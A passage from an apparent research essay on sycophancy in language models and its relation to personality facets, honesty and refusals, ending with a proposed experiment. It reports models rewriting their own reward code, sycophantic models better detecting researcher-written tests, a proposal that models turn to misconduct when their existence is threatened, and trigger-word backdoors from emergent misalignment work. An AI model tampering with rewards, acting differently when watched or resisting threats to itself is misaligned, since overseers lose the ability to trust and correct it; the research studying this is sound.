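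Post-training determined which questions a model yielded on. Two models built from the same base could be about equally sycophantic on average but yield on different items. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting this pattern, compared with 19% for a related model trained by a different route. On the peanut item, the probability that Hermes 3, a released model, would abandon its verdict rose from .12 to .94 when a user disagreed. An average score for yielding can hide such a weakness, just as a person's Compliance score doesn't show the one subject on which they refuse to yield.

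### Does sycophancy spread to other misconduct?

Sycophancy could plausibly lead to worse behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a form of reward hacking, meaning earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. A model that learns to game one score might learn to game others.

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with agreeing with users' political views. In rare cases, the models later rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which they had never been trained to do. The series also rewarded other kinds of cheating, such as falsifying a checklist, so the experiment does not show that sycophancy alone would have led the models to tamper with their reward.

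Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. They trained two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen models, with 20 to 235 billion parameters, on examples of agreeing with users' stated views on topics like politics. They then tested whether the models lied about facts, helped with harmful requests, repeated common falsehoods, or expressed bad values when answering open-ended questions. None of these problems increased by more than 5 percentage points.

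Training a model to yield therefore did little to make it dishonest or harmful. The researchers also didn't find it less willing to deceive or firmer in its refusals, both of which we would expect if the training had made it more polite in the human sense. These results fit the Insincerity account, in which giving way and honesty are only weakly related, but they fit the separate-signals account equally well.

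Still, the test could have missed a real effect. The sycophantic models became better at telling when a researcher seemed to have written the prompt, and the improvement was significant in three of the four. A model that can detect tests and tends to meet expectations might behave better during a safety test than with an ordinary user. The training examples also rewarded agreement rather than praise, so they reveal little about flattery, which is closer to manipulation.

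*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes a much closer link between sycophancy and serious misconduct. It treats them as alternative strategies in the same kind of relationship, where the model is sycophantic in normal conditions and turns to misconduct when its existence is threatened. The tests by Baek and colleagues don't support this proposal, but they can't rule it out because they included no such threat.

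### Narrow training that spreads widely

Other kinds of narrow training do affect behavior outside the training task. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after training models on insecure code. Sycophancy training may differ because agreeing with someone's politics suggests only an eagerness to please, not the malice implied by secretly writing insecure code.

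Follow-up work on the mechanism broadly supports a character-based explanation. OpenAI found an internal pattern that became more active in misaligned models and described it as a misaligned persona. Strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Further training on correct information also moved the model back towards helpful behaviour. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some other patterns became less active in misaligned models, and that restoring certain ones could realign the model. Bad training therefore seems to weaken the model's helpful character in addition to strengthening a misaligned persona.

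Standard safety tests can miss harmful side effects of training. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, describes mixing harmful seafood recipes with normal ones during training. The resulting model behaved well in general but became misaligned when prompts resembled the harmful examples. A study of sycophancy training should therefore run standard safety tests and also look for side effects in conversations like those used for training, such as arguments about politics.

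*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the personality traits of a model given unsafe training whose effects appeared mainly when the prompt contained a made-up word. Without the word, the model scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in a multiple-choice personality test. With it, all three scores rose almost to the top of the scale. Among the Big Five traits, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness fell, while Extraversion and Neuroticism rose.

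The fall in Agreeableness is what we would expect in people, since callous and manipulative people tend to be disagreeable. But models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour poorly, and a model playing a villain would give a villain's answers. The test also gave no facet scores, so we can't tell whether this model had become more argumentative or only more willing to exploit people while remaining charming.

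Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the reverse effect, which they call emergent alignment. They take a model trained only to be helpful and train it on either broad or narrow safety tasks, using written principles from four ethical systems. If good behaviour also spreads, developers might strengthen refusals indirectly by teaching models the right kind of character.

### Training whole characters

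Some developers already train characters directly. *a list of research directions in character training* describes an open method that Maiya and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method starts with a constitution, which is a written description of the character. A stronger model that can see the constitution writes preferred replies, and the model being trained learns from comparisons between these and less preferred replies. It then trains on its own reflections about the constitution and on conversations about it between two copies of itself.

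*Character training side effects* tested several characters produced in this general way, scoring each against its own constitution and all the others. Most models acquired the intended values but also changed on some they hadn't been trained on. A study of facets would need a similar grid of results, with facets such as Compliance and Modesty in place of the constitutions.

To test whether trained characters resist emergent misalignment, *Context Awareness* trained 11 of them on corrupted data. On Qwen 2.5 7B, every character, including those defined by humour or a love of mathematics, gave fewer seriously misaligned answers than the ordinary assistant did after the same training. Most characters also gave fewer such answers on Llama 3.1 8B, but the results varied more.

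The sycophantic character's constitution called for lavish praise and for quickly adopting the user's view after a minor disagreement. The researchers had expected this character to be the easiest to corrupt, but on Qwen it wasn't. This suggests that a strongly sycophantic character isn't especially close to a malicious one. The result is weaker evidence about refusals, because the experiment measured how models responded to corrupt training, not whether the sycophantic character gave in to a user who kept asking for something harmful.

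Even poetic and mathematical characters gave some protection, so the method of training may matter more than the trait. Anthropic reports from its work on Claude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour could be more effective than training on examples alone, and that doing both worked best. An assistant that has learned why it shouldn't help with poisoning might keep refusing in situations its examples never covered, whatever its level of Agreeableness.

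Neither this work nor the research that assigns characters in prompts separates the facets. Shah and colleagues averaged four facets into one score, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) created high Agreeableness by telling a model that it was extremely moral, honest, altruistic, cooperative and humble all at once.

### How the predictions fare

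The table compares the earlier predictions about honesty and refusals with these results. Baek and colleagues trained yielding up, so using their experiment to test the predictions for training it down assumes that reversing the training reverses the effects.

| Account | Yielding trained up or down | Flattery trained up | Warmth trained up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Honesty supported; refusals under pressure untested | Untested | Honesty contradicted; refusals supported |
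| Politeness | Honesty and refusals weakly contradicted | Untested | Honesty contradicted; refusals unclear |
| Compassion | Honesty unclear; refusals weakly contradicted | Untested | Honesty supported; refusals weakly contradicted |
| Insincerity | Supported | Untested | Honesty contradicted; refusals supported |
| Separate signals | Supported | Untested | Honesty probably contradicted; refusals supported |

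All predictions about care are untested, because no experiment measured concern for everyone affected by a reply. A warm model may sound more caring to the user and still ignore someone else affected by the reply, such as a rival café owner.

The last column's judgments about honesty depend on counting factual errors as a loss of honesty, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether warm models deliberately deceived anyone. If the errors came from carelessness or a looser style, the Compassion account would lose its best support, and the errors would no longer count as evidence against three of the other accounts.

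The conclusions about refusals are also tentative, because refusal rates that start near their maximum could hide the increase that the Compassion account predicts. The drop in accuracy is a problem for the separate-signals account, because the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the facts of the originals. But the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they may have missed some errors.

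The Politeness account fits the results worst. It predicts that honesty will rise with warmth and with yielding, and neither experiment found this. This is reassuring for developers, because the account gave them the most reason to fear that making an assistant less sycophantic would also make it more exploitative. But nobody has tested this directly by training an assistant to yield less and then measuring its honesty and refusals.

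### The missing experiment

A proper test would use training to raise or lower Compliance, Straightforwardness, Altruism and Modesty one at a time, giving eight versions of each model. A ninth version, trained on the same conversations with neutral replies, would show the effects of retraining alone. Researchers would then measure yielding, flattery, honesty and refusals in all nine.

The hard part is changing one facet at a time. If the less compliant replies also sounded cold, the experiment would mix two traits, much as the warmth study mixed kindness with validation. Human judges who don't know the purpose of each set should therefore rate the training replies on all four facets. Researchers could then discard any reply that differs noticeably on a facet the experiment isn't meant to change.

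The training examples should also be mundane and unrelated to the final tests. The table gives possible examples for lowering each facet, along with the results that would best distinguish the accounts.

| Facet lowered | Possible training example | Most informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Calmly keeps recommending the earlier train after the user objects without a reason | Only yielding falls (Insincerity), or honesty and refusals fall too (Politeness) |
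| Straightforwardness | Recommends a board game and hides the fact that it takes six hours | Flattery rises alone (Insincerity), or yielding also falls (Politeness) |
| Altruism | Answers the question but offers none of the obvious further help | Flattery and refusals both fall (Compassion), or only refusals fall (Insincerity) |
| Modesty | Takes credit for the user's tidy spreadsheet | Flattery rises (as HEXACO's grouping suggests), or yielding falls (as the Politeness aspect suggests) |

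Tests of yielding should have the user object correctly in some cases and wrongly in others, so that a stubborn model isn't mistaken for an independent one. To measure flattery, researchers could compare how much a model praises a user's own plan with how much it praises a stranger's. Tests of honesty should include cases where a lie would be useful but would please nobody, because a manipulative model would lie there and one that lies only to be kind would not. Tests of refusals should include ambiguous requests and a user who keeps complaining.

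The results could be compared with human data by calculating a side effect for each pair of facets:

Side effect = change in the untrained facet / change in the trained facet

Both changes would be expressed in standard deviations, calculated across a fixed set of models before training. By the estimates given earlier, Compliance and Straightforwardness correlate at roughly .40 to .48 in people. A side effect of about that size in both directions would support the idea that human trait structure transfers to models. A side effect near zero would suggest that developers can change one facet without changing the other. A much larger one would suggest a halo effect.

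Detecting small changes in refusal rates would require large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 94%, researchers would need about 750 requests for each version of the model. They should also repeat each training run several times and use models from more than one developer, because the same warmth training changed refusal rates in opposite directions in different models.

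A smaller experiment could start by lowering only Compliance and Altruism in one open model. Lowering Compliance would test whether developers can stop the assistant from yielding without making it less honest or less firm, which is the change they most want. Lowering Altruism would test whether the assistant refuses to name the sedative out of the same concern for people that makes it praise the soup shop.
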